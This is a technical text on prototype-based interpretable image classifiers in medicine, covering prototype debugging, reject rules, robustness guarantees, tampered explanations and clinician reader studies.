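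Simulations suggest that the improvement came from the human judgments themselves. Liu and colleagues generated pictures of fictional insects whose class depended on head and body size but not on tail length or texture. They simulated a person's similarity judgments with a weighted distance over these four features. The simulated person classified each insect by choosing the more similar of two examples, one from each class, and was right 89.7% of the time when an ordinary network selected the examples and 94.9% when the network had been trained on the simulated person's triplets. Accuracy fell to 72.3% when the researchers instead made triplets from the class labels, treating images of the same class as more similar.

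Human judgments can also conflict with the classification task. A person may find a moth more similar to a particular butterfly than to another moth. In the simulations, leaving out triplets that contradicted the labels made the examples more useful for classification but slightly less similar-looking. A builder therefore has to decide whether the display should reflect overall visual similarity or only similarity in the features that matter for the task.

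The choice of judges also matters because people without medical training may compare X-rays by brightness or body shape, while a radiologist looks for shadows in the lung. Liu and colleagues warn that judgments from one population can build its biases into the embedding. Expert judgments are expensive, and 10,000 images form almost 50 million pairs, so nobody can collect a judgment for every pair. Triplets require fewer judgments because a sample of them is enough for training. Category choices require even fewer, since their number grows only in proportion to the number of images, but they reveal less about which images look alike within a category.

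### What a model loses if it sees only what people see

Hoffmann and colleagues also added invisible noise to the training images to make ProtoPNet resistant to it. The right-hand column gives the share of photographs in which they could still move at least one of the five best-matching prototypes.

| Backbone | Training | Accuracy | A prototype could be moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 75.8% | 99.5% |
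| ResNet-18 | With noise | 56.3% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 79.6% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34 | With noise | 58.8% | 27.0% |

This training lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and the problem remained in more than a quarter of the photographs. These figures come from small networks and one fast training method, so they do not show how much accuracy would be lost with the best current method. Random JPEG compression lowered the networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs by at most 2 points. Removing one known artefact reduces accuracy much less than forcing a network to ignore everything that people can't see.

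Some of the lost accuracy was not useful. The network that relied on image compression scored 80.2% on test images with the same flaw, compared with 75.8% for the network trained on ordinary images, but it would lose this advantage in any clinic that saved its images differently.

Other patterns that people can't see may be real signs of disease. In the adrenal study, two steroids that predicted little on their own were useful as a pair, and a doctor comparing two steroid profiles by eye would probably miss this. A network that had to match the doctor's sense of similarity might stop using the pair.

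Training on human similarity judgments does little to help people who attend to the wrong features. In one of Liu and colleagues' simulations, the simulated person looked only at tail length and texture, both unrelated to the class. The network trained on that person's triplets led them to the right class 75.9% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the ordinary network. When the person weighted all four features equally, the figures were 100% and 92.9%.

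A builder can keep a pattern that people cannot see if it improves accuracy, but should not then present the match as a visible likeness. The builder could add a caption explaining that the model matched the two cases on measurements the picture does not show, and list those measurements if they have names. The builder also has to test the model on patients from other hospitals and machines to find out whether the pattern is a sign of disease or a trace of the scanner, because the matched images will not show which it is.

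## Correcting the model, refusing unfamiliar cases and bounding errors

If tests show that a prototype represents a scanner artifact rather than a sign of disease, someone has to remove it. Each prototype in a ProtoPNet has its own picture and weights, so an expert can inspect the training patches that match it best and, if they judge it irrelevant, have the program set its final-layer weights to zero. Accuracy usually drops because the other weights were trained with that prototype in place, and the obvious next step is to retrain.

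### Why the feature comes back

Retraining can undo the correction. For example, if the builder refits only the final layer, other prototypes that already encode the same feature may take over. After Gautam and colleagues removed two prototypes for the yellow squares on stop signs, eight others took over.

If the builder also retrains the backbone and the prototypes, a prototype may return to the feature, because the training images still contain it and the loss still rewards its use. Suppose every X-ray of one class carries the same printed label. A prototype for the label might lie at a squared distance of 0.01 from the closest patch of each image, while a prototype for a shadow that varies from patient to patient might lie at 0.2. The cluster cost is lower for the label, so training tends to pull a prototype back to it.

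Instead of deleting the prototype, the builder may have retrained the model to rely on it less. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* tested retraining with a penalty on the weights of unwanted prototypes. Many of those weights stayed above zero, and their total grew with the number of prototypes the researchers tried to remove.

The most reliable remedy is to change the images, either by cropping out the label or by spreading the feature evenly across the classes, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with random JPEG compression. But some features, such as the sea behind a seabird, can't be cropped out of every photograph, and an expert may not know in advance what to look for.

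### ProtoPDebug: a list of forbidden patches

Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, designed ProtoPDebug to prevent relapses. In each round, an expert sees every prototype with the five or ten training images that activate it most. If a match looks irrelevant, the program cuts out the area that holds 95% of the activation and adds it to a list of forbidden patches. The expert can also mark good matches as patches to keep. The network then trains further with two extra terms in its loss:

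- The forgetting loss finds, for each class, the highest similarity score between any of its prototypes and any forbidden patch. It averages these scores over the classes.
- The remembering loss finds, for each class, the lowest score between its prototypes and the patches to keep. It averages these with a minus sign, so that higher scores lower the loss.

With ProtoPNet's usual formula, a prototype at a squared distance of 0.01 from a forbidden patch scores about 4.6, and moving it to a squared distance of 1 lowers the score to 0.69. The list of forbidden patches still applies in later rounds, so training continues to penalize a prototype that returns to one. The expert can forbid a patch for all classes or for just one, since snow, for example, may be good evidence for "winter" but bad evidence for "wolf".

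Bontempelli and colleagues put coloured squares on the training images of three out of five bird species. After they marked one example of each square as forbidden, the network classified clean test images as accurately as one trained without the squares. It occasionally relied on water instead, which had not been forbidden.

The same thing happened with natural backgrounds. For one species, the first prototypes showed branches. After the expert forbade those, a new prototype showed a chain. The expert accepted every prototype after two rounds of corrections. Average activation precision, the share of a prototype's activation that falls on the relevant object, rose from 0.68 to 0.88. The F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, rose from 0.56 to 0.62.

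Their medical test used chest X-rays with and without COVID-19, from collections in which image annotations and traces of the equipment revealed the diagnosis. On X-rays from other sources, debugging raised the F1 score from 0.26 to 0.54. This was a large improvement, but the classifier was still poor. Of the 1,744 test images, 597 were positive, so labelling every image positive would give an F1 score of 0.51 for the positive class.

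### Proto-RSet: choosing among nearly equal models

ProtoPDebug is slow because every round trains the network again. Proto-RSet, which *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* introduced in 2025, instead computes a large set of nearly equally good models in advance. When the expert rejects a prototype, the program picks a model from the set that does not use it. It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network, then freeze the backbone and the prototypes. Only the final weights can still vary, and each prototype counts only towards its own class.
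2. Find the weights **w**\* with the lowest training loss.
3. Keep all weights **w** whose loss stays below a chosen limit.
4. For each prototype that the expert rejects, keep only the models that give it a weight of exactly zero.

The third step would be hopeless if the program had to try every combination. Near the minimum, though, a simple formula approximates the loss:

loss(**w**) ≈ loss(**w**\*) + ½(**w** − **w**\*)ᵀ**H**(**w** − **w**\*)

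The matrix **H** records how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The weights that keep the loss below the limit fill an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. Rejecting a prototype sets its weight to zero, which leaves only a flat slice of the ellipsoid. That slice is also an ellipsoid, so the program can find it quickly and repeat the step for the next rejected prototype.

Suppose a class has two prototypes that often match the same images. The loss is lowest when both have weight 1, and changing the weights by *a* and *b* raises it by *a*² + 1.6*ab* + *b*². Deleting the first prototype and keeping the second's weight at 1 raises the loss by 1. If the second's weight is increased to 1.8, the loss rises by only 0.36. If the loss may rise by at most 0.5, Proto-RSet finds this solution. If the limit is 0.3, no solution exists, and the program reports that the prototype cannot be removed without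 exceeding the limit. In one real bird classifier, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another.

Linking each prototype to a single class also keeps **H** small. With 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes, a full final layer has 400,000 weights, and **H** would fill 640 GB at four bytes per number. With one weight per prototype, it would fill 16 MB.

Computing the set took less than 20 minutes for every combination of three datasets and six backbones, and removing a prototype never took more than a few seconds. In a user study, the researchers put coloured squares on the training photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species. They asked 31 people without special training to remove every prototype that focused on a square. On average, participants removed 81 prototypes in 33.6 minutes, including 2.1 minutes of computing time. The table compares this method with other ways of removing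 the same prototypes.

| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 ± 0.7 points |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 ± 10.4 points |
| Penalise the weights and refit the final layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 ± 0.6 points |
| Set the weights to zero, no refitting | Almost none | −6.4 ± 2.9 points |

Some ProtoPDebug runs lost a great deal of accuracy, which the average doesn't show. Deleting the prototypes and refitting the remaining weights is simpler than any method in the table, and it also preserved accuracy in a separate test with randomly chosen prototypes. Each removal took much longer than with Proto-RSet, which matters when an expert is waiting at the screen but hardly at all when a builder makes one list of deletions.

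The model may still be using the squares even if its accuracy holds steady. Proto-RSet limits the loss on the training images, which still contain the squares, so the program may shift weight to another prototype that encodes them. It cannot create a new prototype, because the prototypes are frozen. The expert should recheck the prototypes whose weights rose, then test the model on images with the squares added and removed.

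The removals that Proto-RSet rejects are also informative. The researchers trained a ProtoPNet to sort skin lesions into seven categories and judged that 10 of its 21 prototypes either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Proto-RSet removed nine of them, and test accuracy went from 70.4% to 71.0%. It rejected the removal of the tenth, and when the researchers removed that one anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. Either the prototype captured something real that they had missed, or the model depended heavily on an irrelevant feature that the test images shared. A dermatologist's review and a test on images from another clinic could settle which. If the model depended on an irrelevant feature, its true accuracy is closer to 57.9% than to 71.0%.

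### Learning from ratings

Experts do not have to judge every prototype. In Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2024), *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, crowd workers rated 700 heat maps of bird prototypes from 1 to 5, mainly by how much of the highlighted area lay on the bird. The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, on 500 of these ratings. Shown two new maps, it predicted which one people had rated higher 90% of the time. It then guides three steps:

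1. Reweighing moves mediocre prototypes towards training patches with a high predicted rating.
2. Reselection replaces the worst prototypes, and duplicates, with randomly drawn patches of the same class that pass a minimum rating.
3. Retraining adjusts the whole network with ProtoPNet's ordinary loss.

With a VGG-19 backbone, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 50.4% after the first two steps because the rest of the network no longer fitted its prototypes. After the third step, it rose to 79.6%. Across six versions of the network, average activation precision rose from 73% to 87%.

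Retraining did not bring the old backgrounds back, although nothing in the loss prevented this. Relapse is therefore possible but not certain. The risk is probably greater when a mark appears on every image of a class than when a species tends to sit on branches.

Because workers rated one image at a time, the reward model cannot detect a prototype that matches heads in some images and wings in others. Several highly rated prototypes still covered the same part of the bird. Li, Netzorg and colleagues also acknowledge that people may give low ratings to features, such as texture, that look confusing but help the classifier.

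### IAIA-BL: radiologists' marks in the training loss

Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) built IAIA-BL, a classifier for breast masses that uses expert knowledge from the start of training. They had first tried an ordinary ProtoPNet on mammograms, but it reached high validation accuracy by using regions with no medical relevance.

Their own network first scores the edge of a mass for each of three types (clearly defined, indistinct and spiky), then computes the probability of cancer from those scores alone. A radiologist marked the stretches of the edge that identify its type on only 30 images, a small part of the training set, and other images had a rough outline of the lesion. The loss penalises a prototype for activating outside the marked area or anywhere on an image of another class.

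| Measure | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for the type of edge | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Activation inside the lesion | 94% | 51% | 45–53% |
| Activation on the marked stretches of edge | 41% | 24% | 21–24% |

The ordinary network's lower two figures come from post-hoc heat maps. The marks greatly improved the maps without reducing accuracy, although the differences in AUC are uncertain with 78 test images. But more than half of IAIA-BL's strongest activation fell outside the part of the edge that the radiologist considered decisive. For cancer itself, IAIA-BL's AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for an ordinary network and 0.91 for radiologists, who had more information.

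The percentages also apply to the stretched map, so the penalty could move the map onto the lesion while some of the evidence still comes from outside it. Blanking out the tissue around the lesion would test this.

In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) later tested IAIA-BL on 425 mammograms from one outside source and 104 from another. Although the model still activated on the relevant parts of the lesion, it classified edges less accurately than at the original hospital, as did ordinary networks.

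| Method | What people provide | What the program adjusts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPDebug | Patches to forbid or keep | The whole network | Slow, and a feature missing from the list can take over |
| Proto-RSet | Prototypes to remove or require | The final weights | Another prototype may encode the same feature |
| Reward-based reselection | Ratings of heat maps | The prototypes, then the whole network | Raters may reject useful features |
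| IAIA-BL | Marks on training images | The whole network, from the start | Needs a specialist's time, and may correct only the map |

### When to refuse a case

A corrected model will still receive cases it should not decide, and a reject option passes these to a person. Artelt and colleagues distinguish two reasons to refuse a case: it lies too close to the boundary between classes, or it is very different from the training data. A single threshold cannot reliably detect both.

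The clinic's benign prototype is at (4, 2) and its malignant one is at (8, 10). Under the first rule, the model refuses to classify a lesion that is more than 5 from its nearest prototype. Under the second, it refuses if the lesion's distances to the two prototypes differ by less than 1.

| Lesion | Distance to malignant | Distance to benign | Gap | Distance rule | Gap rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
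| (8, 9) | 1.00 | 8.06 | 7.06 | Accept | Accept |
| (7, 6) | 4.12 | 5.00 | 0.88 | Accept | Refuse |
| (20, 16) | 13.42 | 21.26 | 7.84 | Refuse | Accept |

The lesion at (7, 6) is ambiguous but not unusual. The one at (20, 16) is unlike anything in the clinic's records, but the gap rule accepts it because it is much closer to the malignant prototype than to any other.

LVQ builders often use a single certainty score, but these scores have the same weakness. One popular score, relative similarity, divides the difference between the two squared distances by their sum. It approaches zero for extremely distant cases, but slowly. The score is 0.43 for the strange lesion at (20, 16) and 0.38 for the fairly ordinary one at (6, 5) from the clinic's first example, so a threshold of 0.4 would accept the strange lesion and refuse the ordinary one. Another score, which measures how far the case is from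 the class boundary, is 1.7 for the strange lesion and only 0.4 for the typical malignant lesion at (8, 9). A builder should therefore use a distance rule and a gap rule together.

The right thresholds depend on how much harm wrong answers and unnecessary referrals do. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary referral, the classifier should refer every case with more than a 10% chance of error. LVQ does not produce error probabilities, but a builder can estimate them by fitting an S-shaped curve to relative similarity on labelled cases. Any classifier can look accurate if it refuses enough cases, so its accuracy should be reported with the share of cases it refused.

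Artelt and colleagues also propose explaining a refusal by the smallest change that would have avoided it. For the lesion at (7, 6), raising the second measurement from 6 to 6.07 widens the gap to 1. A doctor can then see that the refusal was marginal and which measurement might be worth repeating.

No distance rule can catch a case whose measurements look ordinary. In EURINE-ACT, the model rated 30 patients with other cancers as low risk, presumably because their steroids resembled those of patients with adenomas. With a neural network, the rule can also miss a very strange image, because it measures distance in the embedding and the backbone may place that image near a familiar one.

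Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, explain why prototype networks often detect unfamiliar inputs. When every similarity score falls towards zero with distance, an input far from all prototypes gets nearly the same probability for every class. But this helps only if the backbone places unfamiliar inputs far from the prototypes. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, showed photographs of birds to PIP-Nets they had trained on skin lesions or bone X-rays. The models treated about 65% of the birds as familiar and never abstained, although PIP-Net's developers had reported good results on such tests. A builder should run this test with images that could turn up in use, such as the wrong body part, a child's scan in an adult clinic or a blurred exposure.

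### How far a case can move before its class changes

A nearest-prototype classifier allows a simple proof that small changes to a case cannot alter its class. Suppose a case is at distance 1.0 from the nearest prototype of the right class and 1.8 from the nearest prototype of any other class. Now change the case by an amount of size δ. By the triangle inequality, no distance can grow or shrink by more than δ. The right prototype is then at most 1.0 + δ away and every wrong one at least 1.8 − δ. The class stays the same as long as

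1.0 + δ < 1.8 − δ, which means δ < 0.4

The guaranteed radius is half the gap between the two distances, which is a cautious figure. If the two prototypes are 2.0 apart, the boundary between them is 0.56 from the case, farther than the guaranteed 0.4. The boundary is exactly 0.4 away only when the case lies on the straight line between the prototypes.

Calculating the guaranteed radius requires unsquared distances. LVQ usually works with squared distances, here 1.0 and 3.24, and half of their gap, 1.12, would overstate the guarantee. With learned feature weights, the radius is also in weighted units, so a large change in a feature with a low weight may count as small.

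A neural network in front of the prototypes weakens the guarantee because it can stretch distances. Khalid and Paaßen (2026) prove in *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training* that if the network stretches distances by at most a factor of *L*, a guaranteed radius of ε in the embedding becomes ε/*L* in the input. With *L* = 4, a radius of 0.4 in the embedding becomes 0.1 in the input, because an input change smaller than 0.1 moves the embedding by less than 0.4.

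A distance of 0.1 is tiny for a photograph. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If these run from 0 to 1 and all change equally, a total distance of 0.1 allows each to change by 0.00026, far less than one of the 255 steps in which computers usually store brightness. The invisible noise used by Hoffmann and colleagues changes each value by up to 8 steps, which could amount to a total distance of about 12.

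### Guarantees and accuracy in practice

Saralajew and colleagues obtain a guarantee for a more flexible model. Its stored patterns, called components, are shared by all classes, and each class has learned weights for which components should be present and which should be absent. The similarity to a component at distance *d* is *e*^(−*d*/σ), so a change of size δ can multiply or divide any similarity by at most *e*^(δ/σ).

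In the simplest case, with positive evidence only and the same σ for all components, suppose the right class scores 0.8 and its closest rival 0.2. At worst, a change of size δ lowers the right class's score to 0.8*e*^(−δ/σ) and raises the rival's to 0.2*e*^(δ/σ). The two scores are equal when δ = ½σ ln 4, or about 0.69σ, so no smaller change can alter the predicted class. The robust version of the model is trained directly on a bound of this kind to make it larger.

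The next table shows results for classifying handwritten digits without a neural network. "Under attack" is the share of test digits that the model still classified correctly after a strong set of attacks that changed each image by up to 1.0. "Guaranteed" is the share for which the proof rules out any successful attack of that size. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 1.0 could turn one pixel from black to white, or shift all 784 pixels by about 9 of the 255 brightness steps.

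| Model | Accuracy | Under attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ, two prototypes per class | 80.5% | 59.6% | 32.3% |
| Components, ordinary training | 87.4% | 68.1% | 0.2% |
| Components, robust training | 87.8% | 62.8% | 15.2% |
| Components, robust training and a more flexible distance | 91.9% | 70.8% | 1.6% |

The true share of digits that no such attack can change lies between the last two columns. The proof for the component model applies the triangle inequality repeatedly and loses precision each time. This is why GLVQ has the best guarantee despite doing worse under attack. All four models are much less accurate than the prototype network of Li, Liu and colleagues, which classified 99.22% of such digits correctly but has no guarantee.

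With a modern backbone, the component model correctly classified 87.8% of photographs of 200 bird species. With this backbone, the proof covers only changes to the embedding. Without a limit on how far the backbone stretches distances, the proof implies nothing about changes to the photograph.

Khalid and Paaßen try to impose such a limit. Their model combines a small convolutional network with one GLVQ prototype per class. During training, they add random noise to each image and penalise the network if the embedding moves further than the image did, which corresponds to *L* = 1. Accuracy was about 98% on digits and about 70% on two sets of everyday photographs. Under a simple one-step attack, the model was consistently more accurate than versions without the penalty or without the prototypes.

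These results do not guarantee robustness, because the penalty only discourages stretching between the training images and the noisy copies drawn during training. A deliberate attack could find a direction in which the network stretches distances more. The theorem requires a limit that holds for every nearby input. Multiplying the largest possible stretch of each layer gives such a limit, but three layers that can each double a distance already give *L* = 8. Khalid and Paaßen report no guaranteed accuracy and call the robustness unsatisfactory, since changes that a person would ignore can still alter the class.

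### A stable class with an unstable explanation

A guarantee on the class does not cover the explanation. Suppose the case at distance 1.0 from its nearest prototype is at distance 1.1 from a second prototype of the same class. No change smaller than 0.4 can alter the class, but by the same argument the order of these two prototypes is guaranteed only up to 0.05, half the difference between their distances. A slightly larger change could make the display show a different reference case for the same diagnosis. If the network stretches distances fourfold, the explanation is guaranteed only for input changes up to 0.0125. Hoffmann and colleagues' noise likewise changed ProtoPNet's explanations but not the species it predicted.

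A builder who wants stable explanations can also compute the second radius and report both radii. If several prototypes are almost equally close, showing all of them is more honest.

The guarantee on the class also does not show that the class is correct. A confident mistake can have a large radius, and so can a case that the model should never have judged. For example, the strange lesion at (20, 16) has a guaranteed radius of 3.92, larger than the 3.53 of the typical malignant lesion at (8, 9). The distance rule therefore has to run first.

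### Manipulated explanations

The noise experiments changed the input, but someone with access to the model or its training data can also change the explanations. Baniecki and Biecek altered a bird classifier so that it explained its answers by comparing birds with parts of cars, and two of its three versions lost less than 3 percentage points of accuracy. They also altered medical classifiers so that a hidden mark in an image changed the diagnosis, while the explanation usually pointed to something more plausible. Good accuracy and a convincing explanation are therefore no evidence that a model hasn't been tampered with.

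Baniecki and Biecek suggest considering concept bottleneck models for uses where security matters. These models first predict features that people have named and labelled, such as "spiky edge", and then compute the class from them. A false feature is easier to notice when anyone can compare its name with the image. But these models usually need labels for every concept, and nobody had yet tested whether they resist hidden marks.

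They also propose using ProtoPDebug to have a human check the prototypes. An expert who reviews every prototype would immediately notice car doors in a bird classifier, but could miss a hidden mark, because the images that illustrate the prototypes may not contain it. Bontempelli and colleagues add that a malicious reviewer could corrupt the model through feedback, so they would allow only trusted people to give it.

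The other defences are ordinary security measures. The builder should control who can change the training data and the weights, and keep a signed copy of the approved model. For designs with projection, an assessor can recompute each prototype from the training image it supposedly came from and confirm that the image belongs to the approved dataset. This check would expose the car parts. A hidden mark is harder to detect from the finished model, so a hospital that buys a classifier also needs to know who trained it and on which images.

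## Testing whether the explanations help people decide

Even if a classifier is accurate and secure and its explanations correctly describe its computation, the explanations may not improve anyone's decisions. A doctor may ignore them, misread them, or find them so convincing that she follows the model even when it is wrong. A reader study tests this by having people judge cases whose answers the researchers already know, with and without the model's help.

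### What to compare

The study needs at least three conditions:

1. People decide alone.
2. They see the model's prediction.
3. They see the prediction and its explanation.

A study that leaves out the second condition counts the effect of the prediction alone as an effect of the explanation. A fourth condition, which replaces the real explanation with random training images of the predicted class, shows whether the choice of examples matters. In the pneumonia experiment by Liu and colleagues, random examples helped people about as much as examples picked by an ordinary network.

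If all participants go through the conditions in the same order, the effects of practice and memory can look like a benefit of the last condition. The researchers can reduce this problem by varying the order and using different cases in each condition. However, participants who have seen the explanations may keep using what they learned from them, so separate groups are safer for comparing the second condition with the third. This requires more participants, because people differ in skill.

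The study also needs enough cases on which the model is wrong. A model that is right 95% of the time makes about three mistakes in 65 cases, too few to show how people react to them. The researchers can add more, although people who notice frequent mistakes may start to distrust the model. They should then report people's accuracy separately for cases where the model is right (*R*) and wrong (*W*). If the model is right in a share *a* of real cases, people's expected accuracy in practice is

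*aR* + (1 − *a*)*W*

Suppose explanations raise *R* from 90% to 94% but lower *W* from 40% to 25%. In a study where the model is wrong half the time, average accuracy falls from 65% to 59.5%. If the model is right 95% of the time, average accuracy rises from 87.5% to 90.6%. The same explanations can therefore seem harmful or helpful, depending on how often the model is wrong. Even when average accuracy rises, the extra mistakes might do more harm than the extra correct answers do good.

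### Measuring reliance

Accuracy alone does not show whether people use the model sensibly. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is the model's actual influence on a person's answer. A common measure of reliance for numerical estimates is the weight of advice:

(first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

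It is 0 if the person ignores the model and 1 if they adopt its estimate. It doesn't show whether following the model was wise, so Nicolson and colleagues also compare the model's error with the error of the person's first, unaided estimate:

- Appropriate reliance means moving towards the model when its estimate was better, or not moving towards it when it was no better.
- Under-reliance means not moving towards the model when its estimate was better.
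- Over-reliance means moving towards the model when its estimate was no better.

Suppose the true age of a fetus is 30 weeks, and four clinicians estimate it before and after they see the model's answer.

| First estimate | Model's estimate | Final estimate | Weight of advice | Type of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 29 weeks | 28 weeks | 0.67 | Appropriate |
| 26 weeks | 29 weeks | 26 weeks | 0 | Under-reliance |
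| 31 weeks | 34 weeks | 33 weeks | 0.67 | Over-reliance |
| 31 weeks | 34 weeks | 31 weeks | 0 | Appropriate |

The first and third clinicians give the model equal weight, but only the first benefits.

A clinician who always moves towards the model gets an appropriate-reliance score equal to the share of cases on which the model is better. If that share is 80%, the clinician scores 80% without judging the advice at all, so a study should report this baseline next to its results. People's estimates also vary from day to day, so some of the movement towards the model happens by chance. A group that repeats the task without advice would show how much.

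A person over-relies on a classifier when they change a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice, and under-relies on it when they keep a wrong answer despite right advice.

### Ten clinicians and a fetal ultrasound model

Nicolson and colleagues tested a modified ProtoPNet that estimates the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. The model sorts ages from 13 to 42 weeks into 13 classes, most of them about two weeks wide. It has 65 prototypes, too many to show a clinician, so the researchers removed small weights and retrained the model. The four prototypes shown then accounted for 80% of its reasoning on average, up from 42%.

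Nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor judged 65 images in each of three stages, at least 24 hours apart. They worked alone in the first stage, saw the model's prediction in the second, and saw the prediction with its explanation in the third.

| Measure | Alone | With prediction | With explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the model's age range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
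| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm", from 1 to 5 | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |

The prediction accounts for 7.8 days of the 9.2-day drop in average error. Of the changes between the last two columns, only the small rise in clinicians' confidence was statistically significant. Their accuracy did not clearly improve, and their trust in the model may have fallen.

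The effect of the explanations varied widely between clinicians. Six became more accurate and four became less accurate, with changes ranging from an improvement of 7.1 days to a deterioration of 4.6 days.

Much of this may reflect how closely each person followed the model. Its average error was 9.4 days, so anyone who copied it on every image would have done better than the average participant. One clinician wrote that seeing which parts of the image the model used had improved their trust and understanding. Their agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another lost interest in the model's opinion because of the explanations and stopped looking at its predictions. Their agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. Neither result shows that the clinician used the prototypes to judge when the model was right.

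A third clinician complained that the boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image". Sonographers normally measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart, so a visual comparison was unfamiliar to them. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this mismatch with their usual method lowered trust. Inaccurate boxes, a known fault of ProtoPNet's display, may also have lowered it.

The researchers found no characteristic that predicted who benefits, after checking several, including age, clinical experience and prior opinions of AI. People who rated the explanations as helpful had tended to improve, but they gave that rating afterwards, so a hospital can't use it to decide in advance who should see the explanations. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a real predictor.

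The sample is also too small to show whether the explanations help. The published test treats the stages as if different people had completed them. Comparing each clinician with themselves instead gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect of explanations from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse, which is compatible with a useful benefit, no benefit or a small harm. If the true effect is the observed 1.4 days and clinicians vary as much as these ten did, a study would need about 80 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

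Another uncertainty is that explanations always came last, after the clinicians had done the task twice, so practice could account for the change in error and the rise in confidence. Practice is less likely to explain the much larger improvement in the second stage, when agreement with the model also doubled.

The study had a clearer effect on one of the clinicians' attitudes. Their average agreement that they would be comfortable using such a model in practice fell from 4.30 out of 5 before the study to 3.50 afterwards.

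### Similar images for lay people and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) reports two much larger experiments. In the first, 623 people without medical training tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, chosen so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two.

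Each participant saw one of four displays, assigned at random. The table shows how much each display changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no AI.

| Display | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar training images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
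| With a language model's explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as one would expect if explanations simply made people follow the AI more often. The overall effect was positive because the AI was right five times out of six. If people reacted the same way to a worse model, the gain from similar images would shrink to 2.5 points at 70% accuracy and disappear at about 61%. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the four displays, so the advantage of similar images over the prediction alone could be due to chance.

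Overall accuracy also treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad. Most of the improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. Since half of the photographs showed melanoma, the overall gain of 6.1 points implies that accuracy on melanomas rose by only about 1 point.

The similar images were a post-hoc explanation. After an ordinary classifier made the prediction, a separate step retrieved three training images with the predicted label that lay close to the new photograph in the embedding. The images therefore always supported the prediction, even when it was wrong. The experiment shows how people react to similar cases, but it did not test a classifier that uses such cases to make its predictions. Users of a prototype network may well react the same way if it displays only the best matches for the winning class, because that evidence is equally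 one-sided. Adding the closest case from the runner-up class would give them evidence to weigh against the prediction.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing in possible diagnoses for cases that covered more than 30 skin conditions. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and 21.5 percentage points more often with it. The physicians who saw only the prediction gained the most, 25.8 points, and those who saw a language model's explanation gained the least, 17.7. Similar images and heat maps fell between the two. Even the difference between the best and worst displays was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that physicians did worse with explanations than with the prediction alone.

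Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resilience. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas lay people use the explanation to form an opinion.

That is plausible, but the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy couldn't have fallen by more than 11.5 percentage points, however much they trusted the AI. The 320 medical students who did the same task are a fairer comparison. They relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong, which supports the idea that expertise protects people.

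The study's measure of individual deference has a related flaw. Xu and colleagues classified participants as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would still miss two such cases in a row 78% of the time, so on a task this hard the measure mostly reflects a lack of skill.

The benefit to physicians is also likely to be smaller in practice. Xu and colleagues selected images so that the AI would be right in about 79% of cases, but its average accuracy across the four main diseases was 48%. If wrong advice has no effect and people respond to correct advice as they did in the study, a gain of 21.5 points would fall to about 13.

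### A box or a comparison image

A randomised experiment in 2022 compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays. In it, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight X-rays with advice from a supposed AI system. One group saw a box around the abnormality, while the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's own, which is a prototype explanation for the whole image.

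When the advice was right, 92.8% of diagnoses were correct with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. Physicians also spent about four seconds less per case with boxes. The gap in accuracy was especially wide for a rib fracture, which 64% of physicians diagnosed correctly with a box and 46% with a comparison image, probably because a typical X-ray of a fracture doesn't show where to look on the patient's X-ray.

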